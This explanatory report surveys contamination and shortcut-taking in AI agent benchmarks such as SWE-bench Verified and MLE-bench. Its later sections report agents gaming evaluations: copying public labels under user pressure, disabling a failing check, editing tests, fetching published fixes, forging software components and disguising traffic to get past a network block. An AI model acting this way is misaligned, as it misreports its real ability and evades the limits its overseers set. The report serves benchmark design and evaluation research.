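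OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each answer or supply the opening words of the reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much about the task.

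All three models reproduced parts of some tasks from memory. Given part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that fix the Django login problem in django-11451, but put them in the wrong place. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identifier alone.

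OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show that a model uses such memories when solving a task. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested this on nine tasks by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve each one in five separate sessions. On django-11451, the model wrote the same patch all five times without analysing the problem or seeing the project's code, and the patch matched the human one. On the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had recited, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem before writing varied patches.

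Song takes identical patches as a sign of memory and varied ones as a sign of reasoning. But the two lines also appear in the Django issue, so a model could produce the same patch repeatedly without remembering it. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how often either happens. Still, the Astropy case suggests that a task may look contaminated when someone asks for the answer, yet the next version of the model may solve it by reasoning.

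### Naming the file from the issue alone

Another way to look for memory is to withhold information that a model would need if it had never seen the project. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name a file that needed changing. The best models were right on up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only up to 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. (The second figure comes from the paper's summary, and its chart shows a maximum of 56%.)

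The chart breaks down the results of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the issues | Correct file named by o3 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% |

Most of the decline is between older and newer issues from the same projects. This suggests that o3 remembered particular issues, and that general familiarity with the 12 projects matters less. Some issues mention the file, but when Liang and colleagues excluded those, o3 was still right on 70% of the Verified tasks. Part of the gap may instead be due to how OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks. They selected tasks with clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess.

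Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a larger gap with a stricter test. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet named every file that the human fix had changed on 63 to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only 8 to 19% of recent issues from SWE-rebench. The strict test is easier on SWE-bench Verified, where fixes usually change only one file. When naming one correct file was enough, the models succeeded on 71 to 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 30 to 39% of SWE-rebench issues. That gap is still large, and the researchers found a similar one with 500 older issues that they had checked for clarity, taken from five other Python projects.

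Liang and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized the code itself. They gave models the code just before each change in the human fix, without the issue, and had them continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, because many fixes are short.

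### Disguising the project

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models recall and how much their scores depend on it. To measure recall, they gave a model a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue piece by piece. Human experts judged whether the model's answers contained details it had not yet been shown. Every model gave clear signs of having seen over 65% of the tasks, though this includes cases where it recalled only a file name or the idea behind the fix. On over 18% of the tasks, it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The experiment covered only SWE-bench Verified, so it can't show how often a model would guess such details about an issue it had never seen.

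They then disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program changed the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones. All the agents used the mini-swe-agent scaffold.

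| Model | Original project | Only names changed | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not given | 42.3% |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop, Gemini's, comes from a test on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Changing the names caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek went into exploring the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

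New names could also make a project harder to understand for someone who had never seen it. A file's name often describes its contents, so disguising it removes useful information as well as a cue for memory. This may partly explain a result in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), where Qwen2.5-14B found the right file in 62% of tasks with the real file paths and 42% with disguised ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues dating from after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This is helpful evidence, but the sample is small. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

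### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

BenchChecker flags a task as contaminated if the model has seen the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the end of the model's training period. To test whether the model has seen the project, it gives the model fragments of code and counts how often the model correctly supplies a rare word that comes next. It doesn't try to make the model recite the fix. When Wu and colleagues tried this on three models whose training data is public, it separated contaminated tasks from clean ones well, with an AUC of about 0.9.

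They then recalculated the ten best results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025, counting only unflagged tasks. Scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 fell the most, from 70.4% on all 500 tasks to 62.1% on the 174 unflagged ones, a drop of 8.3 percentage points.

The unflagged tasks are also harder on average. They include more than half of the tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours, but under a third of those that should take less than 15 minutes. If OpenHands had solved the unflagged tasks in each time band at its usual rate for that band, it would have scored about 67.3% on them. So roughly three of the 8.3 points come from the mix of tasks, leaving about five that memory might explain. Those five could also have another cause, since code that maintainers later rewrote may have been harder to fix.

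Wu and colleagues report that contamination matters most on the longer tasks, where all ten scores fell by at least 20%. OpenHands, for example, solved 6 of 25 unflagged tasks, when its usual rate would give about 8. Seven of the ten results use closely related Claude models, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

The method can miss contamination too. If a project removed a fix before the end of a model's training period, an older copy may still have been in the training data. BenchChecker also doesn't look for issue discussions, which can describe a fix without containing its code. Some of the 174 "clean" tasks are therefore probably contaminated, which would make the measured fall too small.

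### Why widespread recall can have a modest effect

Models seem to remember something about most SWE-bench Verified tasks, yet their scores fall by only several points when researchers try to remove the advantage. These findings are compatible. Let $m$ be the share of tasks that a model remembers something about, $s_1$ its success rate on those tasks, and $s_0$ the rate it would have had without the memory. Contamination then raises its score by

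$$m\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

Suppose a model remembers something about 65% of the tasks and solves 75% of those, but would have solved 65% of them without that memory. Its overall score is then only 6.5 percentage points too high. Many of the tasks are easy enough that a good agent can solve them without remembering them.

All ten leading agents failed 30 tasks even though the fixes had probably been in their training data. In 16 of these tasks, the main problem was that the agents changed the wrong part of the code. One Django task needed a single new line in a function that returns a time zone's name, but an agent edited a different function that processes the name later.

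The effect on scores also seems to be shrinking. GPT-4's best result, from 2023, was 9.5 points lower on the unflagged tasks than on the full set. For the best agent of 2025, the difference was 4.1 points. As agents improve, $s_0$ rises and memory can add less to the score, so most of the rise in scores since 2023 is probably real.

The exception is tasks with unfair tests, where $s_0$ can be close to zero and the result can depend on memory. Contamination may therefore matter little when comparing systems that score 40% and 70%, but a good deal when comparing systems that score above 90%, whose results differ on only a few tasks.

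### The evidence for MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues ran two tests of contamination in 2024, both on GPT-4o. The first measured how familiar the base model was with each competition. They took the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners, and calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive word fragment. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. The researchers found no correlation between this familiarity and GPT-4o's scores.

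MLE-bench rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions, removing the names and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o running in AIDE won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the new ones. The standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the test could have missed a drop of about two points, or a quarter of the medals. The competition data was unchanged, so an agent might still have recognised some competitions from it.

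These results are good evidence that memory did not greatly inflate GPT-4o's score, but they provide little evidence about current agents, which win medals in 70 to 80% of competitions. GPT-4o often failed to submit a valid file, so it may have known winning strategies that it couldn't carry out. A stronger agent could use the same knowledge. Newer models may also remember more, as Claude Opus 4 did in the code-completion test. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated either test on a current model, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

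### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to test a model on issues or competitions newer than the model. SWE-rebench does this for software, and Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new competitions to MLE-bench. But new tasks stop serving this purpose for later models that have them in their training data. The SWE-rebench collections in these studies are also small, with between 50 and 110 tasks. Lower scores on fresh tasks don't prove contamination, because the tasks may be harder or less clear. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the fresh set, and nobody can say how much of that gap comes from memory.

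Epoch AI considers it uncertain whether scores carry over to closed-source projects, because of possible contamination. Private code can test this directly, since models are less likely to have seen it. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, but these are expensive, and outsiders can't check them for faults.

Benchmark makers can also try to keep what they publish out of training data. OpenAI recommends protecting files with passwords and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that identify benchmark files so that AI companies can filter them out. Canary strings work only if companies apply the filter, and the filter will miss the original GitHub projects and Kaggle discussions, which don't contain the strings.

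Finally, developers can check for memorised solutions before they trust a score. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, no model reproduced a complete patch. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Scale AI compared agents' submissions with the reference patches for its own benchmark and found no clear sign of memorised solutions. Such comparisons can catch copying, but they can miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a fix and writes it differently. They can also raise false alarms, because two programmers who understand a simple bug will often write the same line.

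## What agents do during a run when only the score counts

A model may have memorized an answer during training, but an agent can also come across one while it works, in the data files, the grader's output or on the internet. Even an agent that follows every rule can choose the wrong program if it tries hundreds and picks the one with the best score.

### How choosing the best score rewards luck

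An MLE-bench agent can't see its test score, so it normally submits the program with the best validation score. Suppose it has written 100 programs that are all right in 80% of cases, and it checks each one on a different random sample of 400 cases. Chance moves each result by about two percentage points, since the standard error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02.$$

Some programs get an easy sample, and the agent picks the one that was luckiest. The more programs it tries, the luckier the winner:

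| Programs tried | Typical best validation score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 80% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 80% |

This does no harm if all the programs are equally good. But suppose one of the 100 is better, with a true accuracy of 83%. It will get the top score only about one time in six, because it has to outscore the luckiest of the other 99. With only nine others, it would get the top score about half the time. Extra attempts help an agent produce better programs, but they also make a better program harder to recognise.

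A larger validation set reduces the problem because chance affects the scores less. Checking every program on the same cases also helps, since an easy sample then raises all their scores.

### The measured gap between validation and test scores

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such mistakes hurt performance on MLE-bench Lite in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. During AIDE's 24-hour runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while the medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

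The researchers then used test scores, which the rules forbid, to see how much better the agents would do. When the agents searched as usual but the researchers picked the final program by test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When test scores guided the whole search, the gain was 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for one using evolutionary search and 16.6 for AIDE. For the first two agents, picking the final program by test score was enough to get the whole gain, because they had already written programs that would have won more medals but had submitted others.

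Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to quirks of the validation data. Several of the same researchers later suspected that the main problem was instead inconsistent measurement (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026, *AIRA2*). The earlier agents wrote their own validation code and often split the data differently for each program, which made the programs' scores hard to compare.

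In their new agent, a separate program splits the labelled data once. The agent trains on 80%, another 10% provides the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% determines which program to submit. The agent never sees the labels in either of the smaller parts. The table compares this arrangement with one in which agents measure their own results, on 30 MLE-bench competitions:

| Who measures the results | Percentile, 24 hours | Percentile, 72 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours | Medal rate, 72 hours |
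|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate program, with fixed data | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| The agent | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

With fixed measurement, the agent kept improving for three days. Programs chosen by their scores on the 10% that guided its search got better on the test data over time, which suggests that the agent was not overfitting to that 10%. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made almost no difference, and an ideal choice, made with the test scores, would have added only about four percentile points.

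This is good evidence against overfitting in this agent, but the new setup kept the data fixed, hid the labels and stopped the agent from doing its own scoring, all at once. Some of the improvement may come from preventing bugs in the agents' own validation code, one of which gave perfect scores regardless of the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may appear when agents get more computing power.

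Newer models show a similar pattern. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), agents work on 29 machine learning tasks for 24 hours and get a validation score after every submission, while their test scores stay hidden. Average test results rose throughout the 24 hours, although in one run by Claude Fable 5.1 the test score sometimes dropped as the validation score improved. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap between the two scores doesn't by itself prove overfitting. Models that submitted more often did not do better overall. GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its sampled rounds, compared with 7.0% for Fable 5.1.

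### Leaked labels in MLE-bench

Four MLE-bench competitions include files that reveal the test answers, and an agent that uses these leaks can raise its medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points. Warlockee's agent Orze won only silver in Random Acts of Pizza, although a leaked column makes a perfect score possible.

An agent can also use a leak without noticing it. If it trains decision trees on every column in the table, the trees will rely on whichever column predicts the outcome best, even if that column leaks the answer. The agent's code would look ordinary, and a reviewer who searched the logs for signs of cheating might find none.

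MLE-bench's maintainers say this competition should be dropped, but it remains in use. Tam and colleagues included it, with its data unmodified, among the ten competitions in their November 2026 study, where a single competition can noticeably change the average.

### The dispute over test-set feedback

In February 2026, the MLE-bench leaderboard received results from two agents whose scaffolds had used test scores during the run. *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted the results for one of them, LoongFlow, on behalf of its developers. Another user objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate program on the test answers and used the results to choose which to develop, and that such a run measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key". Experiments by Toledo and colleagues support the objection, since their agents gained 9 to 17 points from test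 scores.

A maintainer accepted LoongFlow's results on 20 February. On OpenAI's leaderboard, these results and those of the agent Disarray were marked in a column for known leakage and later moved to a separate table of additional submissions. Warlockee describes Disarray as "disqualified", but the maintainers kept its result on display.

| Agent | Known leakage | All 75 competitions | High complexity |
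|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Yes | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| LoongFlow | Yes | 62.7% | 40.0% |
| MLEvolve | Not marked | 61.3% | 42.2% |

LoongFlow had test feedback and did about as well as MLEvolve, so such feedback does not guarantee an outstanding score. Disarray had a large lead on the hardest competitions, but it is unclear how much of that lead came from the feedback, because Disarray also combined four strong models and nobody has published a run of it without the feedback.

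The leakage column depends on what developers disclose, which gives teams a reason not to mention that their agents used test feedback. Leeroo's developers said that their agent stopped a run once the official grader reported a medal, yet its result stayed in the main table. One participant in the discussion found complete public code for only 15 of the 28 main entries.

BenMyoung submitted Cobra Agent's scores in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* (2026) and said that the agent had chosen its submissions by validation score alone. Other users noticed that the agent's tool for checking file formats ran the full grading program, which also calculates the score and the medal. The published code returns only whether the file is valid, and BenMyoung said that the agent never saw anything else. But part of the software that ran the check is private, so outsiders can't verify that claim.

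They also asked about AI4Code, a competition to put the parts of a programming notebook in order. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861. A bronze medal required 0.853, and no other agent had passed 0.836. One user found that Cobra Agent's published code had the same design as the winning human entry from 2022, which the agent's model could have learned in training. BenMyoung attributed the result to how the agent recovers when it stops making progress. Nobody showed that the agent had broken a rule.

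On 25 April, the day after the notice that paused new submissions, BenMyoung wrote that he would revise his request once the maintainers published new criteria. In May, Warlockee asked to add Orze and declared in the request that the scaffold had not exposed any test signals to the agent. The maintainers plan to fix the known leaks, then archive the current leaderboard and replace it.

Some researchers now avoid comparing results directly with the leaderboard. In their August 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues graded every agent the same way and on the same hardware, and kept the results separate from the public ones because the run conventions differ. *MARS* (2026) lists the official results separately from those of agents its researchers ran themselves.

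### Agents that fetch the published fix

An agent with internet access can often find the human fix for a SWE-bench task in the public version of the project. The model that copied human solutions on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked, so it could solve about two-thirds without copying. For the rest, the copied solution may have made up for a skill the model lacked, or it may only have supplied a function name that an unfair test required.

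Dan and colleagues also found that, with open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the project it was supposed to repair in 25 of those. These figures count visits, not copied fixes, so they can't be compared directly with the 351. A programmer may have ordinary reasons to visit such a site, such as reading a library's documentation.

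In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported far fewer successful cases in older logs. It had tested five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with internet access to install software. CAISI used a language model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Model | Solved by looking up newer code | Passed without a general fix |
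|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts patches that pass the tests but would clearly fail in real use. In one task, a check inside the program failed when two lists overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini switched off the check instead.

Attempts were more common than successes. All five models sometimes edited the project's tests, which gained them nothing because the grader restores the tests before using them. Opus 4 also looked at later changes in some projects' saved history, but not at the fix it needed. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a model never does these things.

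### Network limits and clean-container grading

The SWE-Bench Pro V2 protocol blocks many of these shortcuts. While the agent works, its machine can connect only to the service that runs the model. Dan and colleagues also removed the fix from the project's saved history and disabled web tools that run outside the agent's machine, which the agent could otherwise use to fetch pages.

Closing the network led some agents to forge software components. Software projects depend on other people's code, and an agent that can't download a missing component may be unable to run its work. In three tasks, Gemini made false records of such components or altered stored copies of them. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, another model in the tests, also forged components. Their solutions passed on the machines where the agents had worked, because the forged files were still there.

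For the official grade, the benchmark therefore saves only the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project in a clean container, and runs the hidden tests there. A container is an isolated software environment that starts in the same state every time. All the solutions with forged components failed this second test. Using a clean container also guards against tampering with the software that runs the tests. In the original set-up, a scripted agent could get full marks by tampering with this software, without changing any of the project's code.

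A clean container can't detect a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues also check patches for signs of forgery. Neither the network limits nor the second grading can stop a model from remembering a fix. Their comparison of three scaffolds used the network limits but not the second grading, so its scores lack part of this protection.

### Pressure to raise a visible score

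These reviews show what agents did in particular set-ups but can't show what caused the behaviour. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the conditions. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks, most of them adapted from Kaggle competitions. The agent gets training data and a "public" evaluation set whose labels are also in its workspace. A simulated user then demands a better public score for up to 30 rounds. A hidden "private" set shows whether the agent's model has really improved.

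The researchers ran 13 models three times on each task and counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. They counted 403 of 1,326 runs (30%) as exploitative, including at least one on every task. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for individual families are consistent with 403. The table combines the published rates with others calculated from them.

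| Model or family | Exploitative runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% |
| Five Claude models, on average | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models, on average | 4% |

GPT models mostly copied the labels into their answers, while Claude models more often trained on them. Copying can give a useless model a perfect score. In a task to find characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one.

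GPT-5.4 judged which rounds were exploitative, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 92% of the cases they checked. Most of its errors were missed exploits, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Models with better private scores tended to exploit more often (a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds). A weak model may not see the shortcut or may fail to carry it out, so its low rate doesn't show that it would still exploit less if it were as capable as the others. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex exploited more often than their private scores, which ranked only slightly above the middle, would suggest. Many of their runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, which left little room to improve the private one.

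The researchers also varied the user's tone, with 12 runs per tone across four models and three tasks. By the fifth round, three runs with polite requests had become exploitative, compared with five with abusive messages and nine with demands such as "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!", the standard tone in the main experiment. Results on the private set were best with polite requests and worst with abuse. There were too few runs per tone to give precise rates, but harsh demands did not produce better models.

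Changing the instructions had a larger effect:

| Instruction about the public labels | Exploitative runs |
|---|---|
| None beyond the standard prompt | 12 of 12 |
| A reminder that they are for evaluation, not for training or tuning | 9 of 12 |
| An explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction | 1 of 12 |

AgentPressureBench always leaves an honest way to improve the score. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), removes it by changing the tests of coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. An agent can then pass only by departing from the description, so its pass rate measures how often it puts the tests first, without a judge having to interpret the code. But a pass doesn't necessarily show dishonesty, since a programmer who finds a contradiction might reasonably assume that the description is out of date. A pass is easier to interpret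 if the agent is clearly told which takes priority and has a way to report the conflict.

### Intent, unclear instructions and plain optimisation

An agent that copies labels may be taking the request literally, doing whatever raises the score, or ignoring a limit it has recognised. The copied labels look the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart requires other evidence.

The experiment with different instructions suggests that unclear rules explain much of the behaviour in AgentPressureBench. The user had asked for a higher public score and left the labels in the workspace, and an explicit ban nearly ended the copying. Under the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the shortcut, then reread the instruction and dropped the idea. But the milder reminder should have been enough for a competent engineer, and nine of the 12 runs with it were still exploitative. In one of them, Claude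 Opus 4.6 wrote that it should not train on the labels, then copied them into its answer. It had recognised at least part of the limit, though it may have read a rule about training as permission to copy.

Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent is working around a rule. In one SWE-Bench Pro V2 run, Gemini disguised a request for a software component as traffic to the permitted model service, and the network lock blocked it. Vague instructions don't easily explain this, but it was a single run, and the agent may have wanted only a component it needed for honest work. It would also help to know whether an agent tells the user about a shortcut when it reports its result.

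Optimisation alone explains the cases in which nobody chose to cheat, such as a lucky validation score or a decision tree that relies on a leaked column. These cases need better measurement and cleaner data, because telling an agent not to cheat would not prevent them.

An agent's motive for taking shortcuts hardly matters for its benchmark score, because a closed network and a clean container block them either way. It matters more to someone who gives an agent access to a company's systems, where the network is often open and there is no hidden test set. That person can't infer from a score in a locked environment whether the agent would respect a limit that nothing enforces.

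## How training and tuning on such tasks changes agents

Developers can use the same kind of automatic grade to train an agent by reinforcing the attempts that score well. Training can take thousands of attempts, too many for people to review carefully, but unit tests often grade a patch within seconds. *SWE-RM* (2025) names Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as released models that learned from test results. Developers also tune their systems less directly, by choosing the models, prompts and scaffolds that score best on benchmarks. Either practice can raise an agent's scores with or without making it better at the work itself.

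### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used it to train the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. Each step went as follows:

1. The model attempts 16 tasks, eight times each.
2. After each attempt, a program runs the hidden tests and calculates a reward.
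3. The training program compares each reward with the others for the same task.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text of the better attempts becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. A limit keeps each adjustment small.

The comparison in the third step gives attempt $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two attempts pass and earn 1, while six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Every command in a passing attempt gets the same encouragement, including any that were useless, because the tests grade only the result.

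If all eight attempts at a task pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a task it solves 10% of the time, this happens in 43% of cases. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 tests for the requested behaviour scored 0.25, but one that broke any existing feature scored 0, even if it passed all 12.

Machine learning tasks are slower to grade. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports that one run of an agent's code took 196 seconds on average on a set of MLE-bench competitions. Using similar invented tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each cut the average to 14 seconds. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept real competitions but updated the model after individual experiments rather than whole runs. It rewarded the model for winning medals, the measure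 MLE-bench reports, with about 1 for a bronze or silver and about 2 for a gold. An experiment that crashed earned −1.

Many researchers use a simpler method, imitation. A stronger model attempts the tasks, the researchers keep the runs that pass, and a weaker model learns to reproduce them.

### Collections of training tasks

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. They used SWE-bench's own scripts to extract and check the tasks, but still spent about 200 hours getting old versions of the projects to run. They then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

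Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that labour in *SWE-smith* by breaking working projects. They had a language model rewrite functions badly, made random changes such as deleting a condition, and undid old pull requests. They kept a change if it made at least one passing test fail, and a language model wrote the bug report. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of work. A model of the same size, trained to imitate 5,016 successful runs, solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points more than before training.

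SWE-rebench supplies training tasks as well as fresh test issues. An earlier collection from the same team, SWE-bench-extra, had about 6,380 tasks from some 2,000 projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the automatic collection of tasks to other programming languages.

For machine learning, *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 200 Kaggle competitions into an environment where agents can practise and get feedback. *MLE-Smith* (2025), by many of the same researchers, automatically turns raw datasets into competition-style tasks. *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended that pipeline and combined its output with Kaggle competitions and existing benchmarks to get 5,758 tasks.

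| Training tasks | Method | MLE-bench Lite medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 848 small synthetic tasks | Reinforcement learning | 13.6% to 27.3% |
| 5,758 tasks (*Frontis-MA1*) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 39.4% to 60.6% |
| 288 competitions plus science tasks (Du and colleagues) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 37.9% to 72.7% |

The starting models and scaffolds differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the collections. Within each row, the scaffold stays the same, so most or all of the gain comes from training.

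Training on more tasks doesn't guarantee a better agent. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on the much smaller SWE-Gym. Yang and colleagues had earlier found SWE-smith better by about eight points when they used 500 runs from each. The ranking may depend on which model supplies the runs and which one learns from them.

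### What faulty grades teach

Training tasks have the same kinds of faults as benchmark tasks and are usually checked less. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models examine each requirement in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. If a requirement looked unfair, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, the tests rejected a reasonable fix.

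In one task, the agent must make the data library pandas warn users that it will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. The training step therefore encouraged the model to match the project's wording, which has little to do with repairing software.

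Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks, but the model was learning nothing from most of them anyway. The harmful faulty tasks are those the model sometimes solves, because its attempts then get different rewards and it learns from them. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned anything.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training a model with nine billion parameters on 512 tasks at a time, three times per set:

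| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without the never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks improved results on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro V2, while training on the original tasks helped only on SWE-bench Verified, which has the same format and language as those tasks. The differences are two or three points, and the results of individual runs overlapped, so this is moderate evidence that faulty grades make the gains less likely to carry over to other benchmarks.

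About a quarter of the passing patches in the audited set were wrong. Tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches made no detectable difference to the final scores. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they couldn't show whether the model had become more careful.

### Transfer to other software work

Mehta and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that training carries over to other benchmarks. They trained a model on 1,000 changes to real projects and 700 command-line jobs, then tested it on six other benchmarks. The table leaves out Terminal-Bench 3, an earlier version of Terminal-Bench 4.

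| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features in 91 projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete software systems | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gain on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks out of 20, and each score comes from a single run or a published figure. Still, the combined improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It also holds on the benchmarks released after the researchers collected their training tasks, and in two scaffolds that the model had not used in training. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

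The model seems to have learned mostly to be thorough. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE typically passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions said. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor, although its training tasks contained nothing about compression. The researchers picked these examples from tasks the model had newly solved, so the examples illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

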